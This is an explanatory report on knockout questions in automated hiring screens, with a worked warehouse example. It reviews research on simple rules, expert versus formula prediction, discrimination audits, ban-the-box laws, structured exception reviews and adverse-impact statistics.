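In their model, a list of yes/no features describes each applicant, who also belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives the applicant's productivity. It depends only on the features, so two people with the same features are equally productive whichever group they belong to. The groups differ in how often their members have the better features. If f(x) is greater than f(x′), then

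μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

where μ is the share of all applicants who have those features and belong to that group. In words, the more productive a combination of features is, the more heavily group A is represented among the people who have it.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. For example, the cell "holds the certificate" includes people with and without experience. The rule scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average productivity, and the employer selects people from the highest-scoring cells first until it has enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the outcome by efficiency, the average productivity of the people selected, and equity, the share of them who come from group D.

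Group D may be a legally protected group, but they note that it may also be people whose education or employment history puts them at a disadvantage. The model can therefore describe both harms a yes/no screen can cause.

Their first theorem shows that for any simple rule that puts people of different productivity in the same cell, there is another rule that is at least as efficient and equitable however many people the employer selects, and strictly better on both for at least one number. A more general version covers any rule that ignores group membership and mixes people in this way, including all-must-pass and "at least m of k" rules. They leave open whether the theorem extends to a weighted score used to rank applicants without a cut-off.

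For example, 200 people might apply for a warehouse job, half with standard experience and half with non-standard experience. The two features that matter are the software certificate and experience of keeping stock.

| Certificate | Stock experience | Chance of being able to do the job | Standard applicants | Non-standard applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 70% | 30 | 20 |
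| Yes | No | 30% | 15 | 15 |
| No | No | 10% | 15 | 55 |

The ratio of standard to non-standard applicants falls from 4 in the top row to 1.5, 1 and 0.27 in the rows below, as the assumption of disadvantage requires. Eighty people hold the certificate, and the company has time for 80 interviews. It could interview the certificate holders or use one of three more complicated rules.

| Rule | Capable people interviewed | Non-standard applicants interviewed |
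|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders only | 54 | 25 |
| Both features, with a lottery between equals | 66 | 22 |
| Both features, with non-standard applicants first among equals | 66 | 30 |
| Certificate holders, with 15 people swapped | 60 | 40 |

The last rule leaves out the 15 standard applicants who have the certificate but no experience. A lottery fills their places with 15 of the 20 non-standard applicants who have the experience but no certificate. This raises the number of capable people by six and the number of non-standard applicants by 15. The last rule would also do better than the certificate rule on both measures for any smaller number of interviews.

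The proof uses changes of this kind. A cell that mixes better and worse applicants usually contains someone from group D who is above its average, or someone from group A who is below it. Moving a few such people from group D up, or from group A down, improves both efficiency and equity. The hardest case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must rank some people from group A above people from group D with exactly the same features, and that correcting this improves both efficiency and equity.

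### A reason to discriminate

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem concerns an employer that cares only about efficiency. Such an employer gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group if it already knows all the relevant features. But when its rule ignores some of those features, group membership becomes useful, and using it makes the result more efficient but less equitable.

Suppose the warehouse company looks only at certificates and can now interview just 55 of the 80 holders. A lottery would give it about 37 capable people, and about 17 of the 55 would be non-standard applicants. But 74% of the standard applicants with a certificate could do the job, compared with 54% of the non-standard ones. If the company interviewed only the 55 standard applicants, it would get 40.5 capable people and no non-standard applicants. If it had also asked about stock experience, it would not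 have had this reason to prefer standard applicants, because people with both a certificate and stock experience have a 90% chance of being capable in either group.

The incentive can be strong enough to make group membership the best single question. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, applicants can do the job if they have at least two of three features. Suppose 90% of group A has each feature, 10% of group D does, and the employer wants half of all applicants. If it picks everyone with one particular feature, 91% of those it picks will be capable, compared with 97% if it ignores the features and picks everyone in group A.

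They connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew significantly after the laws came in. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race. The lesson for designers of screens is to be careful about which questions they drop. The model gives no reason not to remove a degree question that provides almost no information about a candidate's ability to do the work, but removing a good question about stock control could leave recruiters guessing from a name or an army address.

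### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that some better rule exists, but it need not be the obvious one, and a more complicated rule isn't necessarily fairer. In the warehouse example, using both features with a lottery between equals finds 12 more capable people than the certificate rule but interviews three fewer non-standard applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which a rule that ranks everyone perfectly, and puts group D first among equals, still admits fewer people from group D than a rule that ignores a feature.

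The better rule may also treat people with the same answers differently. Under the swap in the warehouse example, the employer interviews non-standard applicants who have experience but no certificate, and passes over 30 standard applicants with the same answers. An employer may be free to do this for people with army careers, but the law limits it for groups defined by race or sex. In some cases, the only way to improve the rule requires a lottery between people in the same group with identical features, which would be hard to explain to those who lose.

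The theorems also define disadvantage strictly. Group A's advantage must grow at every step up in productivity, so a difference in averages isn't enough. In one counterexample, group A has an average productivity of 0.182 and group D 0.174, but group D has more people with the best features. A simple rule that uses one feature and group membership then ranks people from group D higher, and no other rule improves on it in both respects. Applicants with non-standard experience could be in a similar position if the few who apply for a post are unusually good.

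An employer's biggest obstacle is that it doesn't have the table of applicants. It would need to know that people with experience but no certificate succeed 70% of the time, and it can't learn this if it has never hired any. With a handful of hires a year, its estimates would mostly reflect luck.

### Why simple rules often predict as well

Statisticians divide a rule's expected squared error into three parts:

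prediction error = bias² + variance + random error

Bias is the error a rule makes because it is too simple to describe the world. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the rule to one sample of people when another sample would have given a different rule. A complicated rule usually has less bias and more variance. With little data, the extra variance can outweigh the reduction in bias, so a simpler rule can predict better.

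In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) showed that a rule can be crude and still predict well. Regression, the standard statistical method, calculates a weight for each predictor from past cases. Dawes compared it with putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights. The figures are correlations between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, with the regression weights tested on new cases.

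| What the rule predicted | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychiatric patients | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression did better only with the largest set of data. According to Dawes, it needs some 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. For six screening questions, that means 90 to 120 hires whose performance the company has measured. If the company hires five supervisors a year, collecting that data would take around two decades.

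Even random weights worked surprisingly well, provided that each predictor counted in the right direction, because different weightings of the same predictors usually produce similar scores. If two predictors are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of predicting a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had a positive score.

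Equal weighting depends on choosing good predictors. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines when equal weighting cancels out the benefit of adding a predictor. For example, in the figures from earlier sections, a job knowledge test has a validity of 0.40 and relevant experience 0.07. If the two are uncorrelated, adding them with equal weight gives a combined validity of (0.40 + 0.07)/√2, or 0.33, so the test alone would predict better. An employer that gives one point each to a good question and five poor ones has the same problem.

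Dawes's results support simple points rules. Every rule in the comparison let a high score on one predictor make up for a low score on another, so the results don't support knockout questions.

### Evidence for fast-and-frugal rules

Knockout questions get more support from research on fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the information. Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Ecological Rationality*, tested one on personnel selection. To choose between two candidates, the rule first compares them on the measure that best predicts performance. If they differ enough, it picks the higher scorer and stops, so later measures can't change the decision, just as later answers can't undo a knockout question. Otherwise it goes on to the next measure.

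Researchers tested the simple rule on 236 people whom an airline had hired, using their scores for mental ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview to predict which of two people would get the better performance rating about three months later. The rule beat logistic regression, which weighs all three scores together, for every amount of training data, and it used fewer than 1.5 of the scores on average. None of the three machine-learning methods tested beat it. But no method predicted the ratings well. Even the simple rule stayed below 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

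Luan and colleagues then simulated 1,728 sets of conditions to find out when each method works better. Regression was more accurate than the simple rule in 44% of samples with 30 pairs of candidates, 49% with 100 pairs and 65% with 1,000. The simple rule did relatively well when data were scarce and when one measure predicted performance much better than the others.

Other fields have produced similar results. *Bibliometrics-based heuristics* (2018) cites a comparison across 20 prediction tasks, from psychology to transport, in which a related rule predicted more accurately than multiple regression. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, found that fast-and-frugal trees of five lines or fewer predicted software defects better than leading methods. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics*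 (2018), which supports simple rules, says that complex models are better in some settings and mentions a small decision tree for choosing between fast-and-frugal trees and regression.

These findings don't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who compare rules when the productivity of every kind of applicant is known. Dawes, and Luan and colleagues, ask what happens when an employer has to estimate that productivity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that scarce data can be a good reason for a simple rule, but they regard the loss of equity as a further drawback.

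The airline study only weakly supports using an ordinary knockout form. Its rule began with the best available predictor, whereas many forms begin with a degree or years of experience, which predict very little. The rule also compared two candidates on graded scores, while a knockout form checks each applicant separately against a cut-off, which discards differences in degree. The airline had hired all 236 people in the study, so nobody could tell whether the rule would have rejected good applicants who were never hired. Neither Luan and colleagues nor Dawes reported accuracy separately for people with non-standard experience. A rule can be the most accurate on average and still misjudge most of these candidates if they make up a small part of the data.

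### Requirements that no points can offset

Some failed answers are enough to rule out a candidate. If a truck driver's licence is worth only one point out of six, a driver who does well on everything else would pass without being legally able to drive. The warehouse form's two absolute requirements, the right to work and night shifts, shouldn't be scored as points either.

An employer can treat these few requirements as knockout questions and add up points for the other answers. Knockout questions compound even when they are necessary, but rejecting someone who lacks a required licence isn't wrongful, because that person can't do the job. The software can check these requirements first and stop as soon as one is missing.

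Any other knockout question needs a reason why nothing else could make up for a "No". In the United States it may also need a separate legal defence, because the Supreme Court decided in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that an employer can't justify a discriminatory step by pointing to a balanced final result. If the employer can't give such a reason, the answer should count towards the points score instead, or the question should be left out if it predicts too little.

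With its rewritten questions, the warehouse company could reject people only if they have no right to work, can't work nights or have never directed anyone. It could give one point each for having written reports, having kept stock records for at least a year, and having used any stock system, on a computer or on paper. Two points would be enough for an interview, and a recruiter would read the "Not sure" answers.

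The sergeant, the carer and the immigrant would probably all score three. Someone who has led volunteers and written reports but never kept stock would score one, and the company would reject them. A person who ran a hospital store on paper records but never had to write a report would score two and pass, and could do a short writing exercise at the interview.

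## Fixed rules or human judgement

The warehouse company's revised form leaves some decisions to a recruiter, who reads the "Not sure" answers and may notice experience that earned no points. The company has to decide how far the recruiter can depart from the scoring rule. Most research on hiring supports keeping to fixed rules, but those rules usually rested on much better evidence than a question about degrees.

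### Why formulas predict better than experts

A fixed rule treats every application the same way, whereas a recruiter might hold a career gap against one applicant and overlook a similar gap in another without anyone noticing. A mistake in a rule affects every applicant, but the rule is written down in one place, so an employer that finds the mistake can correct it for everyone at once.

Consistency also improves predictions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. In each, a formula and human experts had predicted the same outcome from largely the same information. The formulas added up scores, either with equal weights or with weights calculated from past cases. The experts used their judgement, alone or in a group. The table shows how closely each set of predictions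 correlated with the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If the warehouse company rejected the lower-rated half of its 100 applicants, it would wrongly reject about 16 people at a validity of 0.28 and about 13 at a validity of 0.44.

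The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information the formula left out. Kuncel and colleagues put this down partly to inconsistency. They cite research in which statisticians worked out how much weight an expert gave each piece of information on average, then applied those weights to every case. This predicted better than the expert did, which means that when experts departed from their usual weights, they mostly made their predictions worse.

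The advantage of formulas over experts varies. A formula fitted to one set of people predicts less well for another, and under the strictest correction for this, the formulas did no better than the experts on two of the five outcomes. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found formulas about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour, but substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies. Still, formulas generally do at least as well as people. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion about selecting staff and students, and add that practitioners seldom use formulas.

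### When managers overrule a test

In most companies, a manager sees a test result and then decides whether to hire the applicant. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines a retailer whose 1,363 US stores changed from informal hiring to this arrangement. Between June 1999 and June 2000, the stores replaced a short paper form with a computer application that included a 100-item personality test. Managers saw each applicant's result as a colour: red for the lowest-scoring quarter, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. They then interviewed and hired much as before.

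People hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the racial mix of hires didn't change. Autor and Scarborough explain this with a model in which a test shifts hiring between groups only if it rates a group more or less favourably than managers did. If the test and the managers are equally biased, or both unbiased, the test mainly helps managers choose better candidates within each group.

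This is good evidence that a formal test need not reduce minority hiring, but it is not evidence that a test increases it. Scarborough held a position at the company that supplied the test, although the data agreement placed no limits on the conclusions beyond requiring factual accuracy.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked at what managers do when they disagree with such a test. Their data came from 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Managers saw each applicant's score, which was green (best), yellow or red (worst), and could ignore it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-scoring one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

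Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Some managers later hired people they had first passed over, which allows a more direct comparison. Green and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one did. Workers hired as exceptions also showed no sign of working faster, though only about a quarter of all hires had a record of output.

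Managers may have been overconfident, or may have preferred people like themselves. Hoffman and colleagues mention Rivera's case study of elite professional firms, where shared leisure activities were among the strongest influences on who got hired.

The study's data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled work, and that the managers in their data generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

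### Discrimination where employers have more discretion

People using their own judgement can also treat groups unequally. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, four to each, and counted the callbacks. They randomly assigned each applicant a name that suggested a race and a sex, along with internships, computer skills and other credentials.

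In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18% to 28% fewer callbacks than White men with equivalent CVs. Hispanic women showed no significant gap. Black men had the largest gap, at 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs. In management, a Black man would have to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a White man gets from five.

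Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an employer combines two things: its impression of an applicant and facts it can check. The impression gets weight E and the facts get weight 1 − E. Employers read some groups less accurately than others, so random error in the impression has variance B for the majority and B/π for a minority group, where π is between 0 and 1. Errors in the facts are the same for everyone. The employer's overall assessment of the minority group then has extra variance of

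E² × B × (1/π − 1)

If the employer halves the weight on its impression, this extra error falls to a quarter of its original size. In the model, fewer people clear a high bar when assessments are less reliable, so the group gets fewer callbacks. This prediction assumes that employers keep relying on impressions they form badly. An employer who allowed fully for the error would put less weight on the impression, and the prediction could weaken or reverse.

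The researchers used the randomly assigned credentials to test the model. Callbacks rose for applicants with an internship in sales or client work, and for those with both programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs with little discretion, these credentials narrowed the callback gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points, respectively. The gap in those jobs was initially only about two points, so the estimates imply that it closed completely. In jobs with a lot of discretion, the credentials made no difference to the gap.

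Braun and colleagues assigned names and credentials at random, but not employers' discretion in screening. They couldn't see how each employer screened, so they estimated discretion from the occupation, rating it higher for analytical and interpersonal work and lower for routine work. High- and low-discretion jobs also differ in pay, in who applies and in much else. After a correction for testing six credentials at once, the difference between the two kinds of job remained significant only for the internship.

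A separate check compared occupations by how often their advertisements mentioned tests, certificates, background checks or minimum grades. Gaps were about 0.9 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in these mentions. But a handful of occupations accounted for most of the variation in mentions, and under a stricter calculation, the probability of such a result by chance was about 15%.

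The researchers barely tested yes/no screens. They skipped advertisements that used a company's own application form or required a licence at the time of applying, where applicants would usually meet a knockout question. They also sent the applications before much of the recent growth in automated screening. Braun and colleagues expect automated screening to narrow callback gaps where it replaces a subjective reading of CVs, but have not measured this.

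Every fictitious applicant had a degree from a well-known public university, so the audit supports checkable criteria only as a protection against unequal treatment by race and sex. Having a degree is also a checkable criterion, and all of these applicants would have met it, but the sergeant would not.

### Experience that nobody foresaw

The best argument for human judgement is that a person can recognise an equivalent the employer never thought to list. Imagine an applicant who managed supplies at a refugee camp for six years. The revised warehouse form has a question about keeping stock records "in any kind of store or depot". The applicant isn't sure whether a row of tents counts and honestly chooses "Never". A recruiter who read two lines of the CV would see that the answer should be different.

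The studies so far hardly tested this ability. Kuncel and colleagues compared ways of weighing information that had already been collected from ability tests, interviews, practical exercises and similar measures. In a yes/no screen, the damage often happens earlier, when six years of running supplies are recorded as a "No".

There is evidence that experts' insights, beyond what a formula would pick up, add almost nothing to predictions on average, which is a good reason to be wary of a recruiter's hunches. But rare cases have little effect on an average. If two applicants in 100 have experience that the form misses, a recruiter who recognises it in both will barely change the correlation between predictions and outcomes for the whole group, even though that recognition could decide whether those two get through the screen.

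The managers in *Discretion in Hiring* were overruling a test that predicted how long people would stay. A recruiter who overrules a degree question has much less to lose, because the question has a validity of about 0.10. Applying poor questions consistently does not make them good predictors. Adding up education level and relevant experience with equal weight gives a validity of only about 0.12 if the two are unrelated. Autor and Scarborough retell a story of foremen at a Philadelphia factory in the early twentieth century who threw apples into a crowd of job-seekers and hired the men who caught them, a yes/no screen that could have been applied with perfect consistency.

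The research is a good reason to replace unaided judgement with a sound test and a formula, but a much weaker reason to let a crude proxy reject people without human review. However, recruiters may recognise unusual experience more readily in people who resemble them, and a second look with no rules could bring back the gaps that Braun and colleagues found.

### What happened when employers stopped asking about criminal records

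An employer can also leave more to judgement by deleting a question. Many US states and cities have "ban the box" laws that require employers to delete the question about criminal records, though most of these laws still allow a background check later.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested how ban-the-box laws affect callbacks. They sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place introduced its law in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. Each employer received applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and the researchers randomly varied whether applicants had a felony conviction.

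Employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without a record at a rate 63% higher than applicants with one. The next table shows callback rates at the companies that removed the question. The rates are calculated from figures in *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty policies.

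| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

In relative terms, the gap grew from 7% to 43%. White men with records gained a lot, while Black men with records gained much less. Black men without records lost callbacks because they could no longer show that they had none. Agan and Starr think that employers were guessing at records from race and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates. The simplicity theorems predict such guessing, but these employers seem to have assumed a larger difference than the facts justified.

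Agan and Starr also gave some of the young men in the experiment a one-year gap between jobs, and some a GED instead of a high school diploma. Neither made any difference to callbacks, which is somewhat encouraging for applicants like the carer. But a year out at 21 is much less conspicuous than three years out in the middle of a career, so the result may not apply to them.

Researchers disagree about whether ban-the-box laws changed employment. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that the laws lowered the employment rate by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a 2025 working paper published by the US Census Bureau, corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws. With those corrections, the smaller survey still shows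 the declines, but a larger survey with more power to detect an effect shows none.

*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the period to 2019 and found no consistent effect on the employment of Black, white or Hispanic men without a four-year degree. For young Black men, the estimate was negative up to 2014 and positive afterwards. The negative estimate came mainly from laws that covered only jobs in state government, which employed about 2% of the sample. Kaestner and Wang consider an effect of that size implausible. They say their data might not reveal a small effect, and they suspect that many employers ignored the laws. In one survey they cite, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis area still had the question on their forms in 2016.

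These results are compatible with the experiment, which measured callbacks at companies that removed the box. Employment surveys cover everyone in an area, including people whose employers never had the box or never removed it. A rejected applicant may also find work elsewhere. The callbacks are therefore better evidence of how recruiters behave, while the surveys suggest that any effect on total employment was small or hard to detect.

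Removing a degree question is less likely to make recruiters guess in the same way, because they can usually still see on the CV whether an applicant has a degree.

### Reviewers who follow the software

Having a person make the final decision may not remove a screen's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between candidates for 16 occupations, and some of these people received recommendations from a simulated AI model. People who worked alone, or with a model that had no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the model favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The researchers set the model's bias, so the 90% is not an estimate of bias in real hiring.

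Store managers also followed advice closely. At the retailer that Autor and Scarborough studied, the company discouraged managers from hiring applicants with a red score, and fewer than 1% of hires had one. The test was useful, so this probably did little harm. If the colour had instead depended on whether applicants had a degree and an unbroken work history, managers who followed it as closely would have rejected all three of our applicants.

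Managers at the 15 service firms made the opposite mistake and overruled a good test too often. A person at the end of the process won't necessarily correct errors or form an independent opinion. Where applicants have a legal right to human review, that right does little for them if the reviewer simply confirms the software's answer.

### A structured exception route

According to Kuncel and colleagues, people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. An employer can therefore have a reviewer decide whether a particular "No" should have been a "Yes", but not whether the applicant seems like a good fit. The fixed rule then makes the decision with the corrected answer.

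An employer that can't rewrite its form yet could add such a route to the original six warehouse questions. The software would still automatically reject candidates who answer "No" on the right to work or night shifts, but it would flag a "No" to any of the other four questions for checking, much as Oracle's "to be verified" status does. It would also have to record every failing answer, not just the first.

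The company then writes down what it accepts in place of each requirement, before it sees any applications:

| Question | What the company accepts instead |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | A foreign degree of the same level, or two years of work that included writing reports |
| Five years supervising in logistics | At least one year in charge of a crew, in any organisation |
| Named warehouse-software certificate | A year of using any stock system, or a pass in a short stock test |
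| No gap longer than six months | A pass in the same test |

The list covers all three applicants. The sergeant's depot reports count in place of the degree, and the army's stock system counts in place of the certificate. The immigrant's degree is accepted, and the carer takes the test. Without the list, a second review of applicants who missed one question would not have included the sergeant, who missed two.

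The second look is for people who still miss one requirement after the company has applied the list. A reviewer could find the person from the refugee camp at this stage. The reviewer reads the relevant part of the CV and answers a narrow question, such as "Has this person kept stock records for at least a year?" If the CV doesn't have enough detail to answer the question, emailing the applicant might help.

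The reviewer should answer before seeing any model's recommendation, and preferably without seeing the applicant's name. J-PAL suggests hiding names as a possible remedy for the guesswork that followed ban-the-box laws, but notes that nobody had tested the effects of doing so in the United States.

Finally, the reviewer records the decision and the evidence for it, such as "six years in charge of supplies for a camp of 4,000 people". "Strong candidate" is too vague to apply to the next applicant. If a reviewer accepts experience of running a camp store in March and refuses it in June, the record makes the inconsistency easy to find. The company can also add camp stores to its list, so that the next such applicant passes without a review. It then applies a good judgement consistently, which is how the statisticians' copies outperformed the experts.

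Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit the number of exceptions each manager makes. That seems sensible when the test is good, but it would work badly here. A post near an army base might attract twenty supply sergeants in a month, and a manager limited to five exceptions would have to turn away the other fifteen regardless of their ability.

Some evidence supports the parts of this approach, but the case for the whole is inferred from that evidence. A trial could show that reviewers miss most of the unusual cases or approve nearly everyone.

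### What a second look costs

Suppose an employer with ten such vacancies a year receives 1,000 applications, and 300 applicants are one answer short of passing after it applies the list. At three minutes each, a second look at these applications takes 15 hours. If a recruiter's time costs $40 an hour, that is $600, or $2 for each application reviewed. Interviewing all 300 applicants at the earlier figure of $60 each would cost $18,000.

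Suppose the reviewer sends 30 of them on to an interview. As before, a wrongful rejection costs the employer $240 and a wrongful pass costs $60. The reviewer's time costs $600, so the second look pays for itself if at least 8 of the 30 can do the job. If 15 can, the employer gains $3,600 from finding them, loses $900 on the other 15 interviews, and comes out $2,100 ahead after paying for the reviewer's time.

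If a wrongful rejection costs only $20, as in the example with 3,000 applicants, all 30 would have to be capable for the employer to break even. The employer can still use the list of equivalents at almost no cost by offering the entries as answers on the form and having the software count them.

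## Testing a screen for wrongful and unequal rejection

Most of the figures for the warehouse company so far have been assumptions. The company can replace them with measurements by testing the form before launch and then checking how it affects real applicants.

### Running the form on current employees

The cheapest test uses the company's current employees. Suppose 30 supervisors whom the company rates as good answer the original six questions as they would have on the day they applied. If six of the supervisors answer "No" to the degree question, the form would have rejected a fifth of the group.

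The opposite result, in which all 30 supervisors pass, is much weaker evidence. If the company has required a degree for years, all 30 will have one, and survivorship bias will make the question look harmless because the people it rejected were never hired. Under the Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, people in such a study should, as far as feasible, resemble the candidates normally available in the labour market. The company can get closer by including supervisors who were not screened by the rule, such as those promoted from the warehouse floor or hired before the rule existed. Thirty is also a small sample, so even if none of them fails a question, the true failure rate among good supervisors could be as high as 10%.

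Some weaker supervisors should answer the questions too. If a fifth of them also fail the degree question, the question doesn't separate good supervisors from weak ones. But this comparison can make a sound question look useless, because the company never hired the applicants who would have done worst.

### Matched applicants who differ only in route

A company can use invented applicants to test how the screen treats careers that none of its current employees have had. It writes CVs in pairs that match in tasks, years of experience and crew size, and differ only in where the person worked. For example, one applicant ran a night crew of 14 in a distribution centre for nine years, and the other did the same in an army depot.

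Castleman and colleagues explain the logic of such tests. An applicant who has all of another's relevant qualifications and more should rank higher, and two applicants with the same relevant qualifications should be treated equally. The tester therefore knows the correct result without relying on recruiters' decisions, which can be wrong or biased.

The pairs need checking, because rewriting a CV can change its facts. Chen and Xiao used an automatic check for missing facts and added skills, which ruled out 5 of their 510 CVs. Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs by hand and removed 4 with minor errors. For a test of routes, someone who knows both careers, perhaps a former army quartermaster, should confirm that the two jobs are equivalent.

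Two people then fill in the form separately for each invented applicant, since a cautious person and a generous one may answer differently. Suppose that in 28 of 40 pairs both applicants get the same result, in 11 only the standard applicant passes, and in one only the non-standard applicant passes. If the route made no difference, the 12 split pairs should divide about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

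Forty pairs are enough to find a large effect like this one, but Gao and colleagues used 24,024 paired postings for each model to measure differences of a few percentage points between names. The company should also include pairs in which one applicant can't keep stock records, because a form that passed everybody would get a perfect score on pairs of equally able applicants.

Once real applications arrive, software can make a similar comparison for each one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that replaces the details revealing an applicant's group with those of the most favoured group, scores the application again and flags it if the decision changes. Barach tested the method on US census records, using high income as a stand-in for passing the screen. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of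 the people harmed by those details, compared with 6% when group membership guided the review.

Barach counts people as harmed if changing the details would have changed the result, so these figures don't show whether those people were qualified. The method also detects only the influences an auditor lists. An auditor who lists names and ages but not army addresses could miss the sergeant's case.

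### Selection rates for the whole form

Suppose the company launches the original form anyway, and 600 people from one group and 400 from another apply. The form passes 360 of the 600 and 180 of the 400. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

A significance test shows how easily luck could produce such a gap. The usual one is the z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

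Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined, 540 out of 1,000. The numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.032, so z is about 4.7. If both groups had the same chance of passing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a gap statistically significant.

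Now suppose only 40 people apply, and the form passes 12 of 20 in one group and 9 of 20 in the other.

| | 1,000 applicants | 40 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60% and 45% | 60% and 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| Probability of so wide a gap by chance | About 3 in a million | 34% |
| 95% interval for the true ratio | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 1.37 |

The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by luck, so a large z doesn't confirm that the true ratio is below 0.8. DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston* criticises a court ruling for confusing the two, because the standard tests only check whether the rates differ. With 1,000 applicants, the company can be almost certain that its form favours one group even if the true ratio is 0.85.

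Both measures work poorly in small groups. If two groups of 20 each have a 50% chance of passing, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time by chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that the rule often flags harmless practices and misses many cases of real discrimination. The z-test flags fewer harmless practices but misses more real discrimination. If the true pass rates were 60% and 45%, it would detect the gap in only about 15% of samples with 20 people in each group. To detect this gap four times out of five, the company would need about 175 applicants in each group. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, conclude that significance testing is of limited value in small samples.

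In very large samples, even a trivial gap between groups becomes statistically significant. *Unintended Consequences of EEO Enforcement Policies* uses simulations to show that the size of an applicant pool can affect the test's result more than how much the procedure discriminates.

Experts disagree about whether the four-fifths rule or a significance test should come first. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule isn't an appropriate test statistic and prefers significance tests. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* defends the rule as a practical measure, because a significance test may miss even a large real difference in a small sample. For small numbers, it also checks whether changing one hire would reverse the result. If an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the Black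 hiring rate is 0.75 of the White rate, which is below four-fifths. Replacing one White hire with a Black one would make the Black rate higher, so the agency would not treat the result as adverse impact without other evidence.

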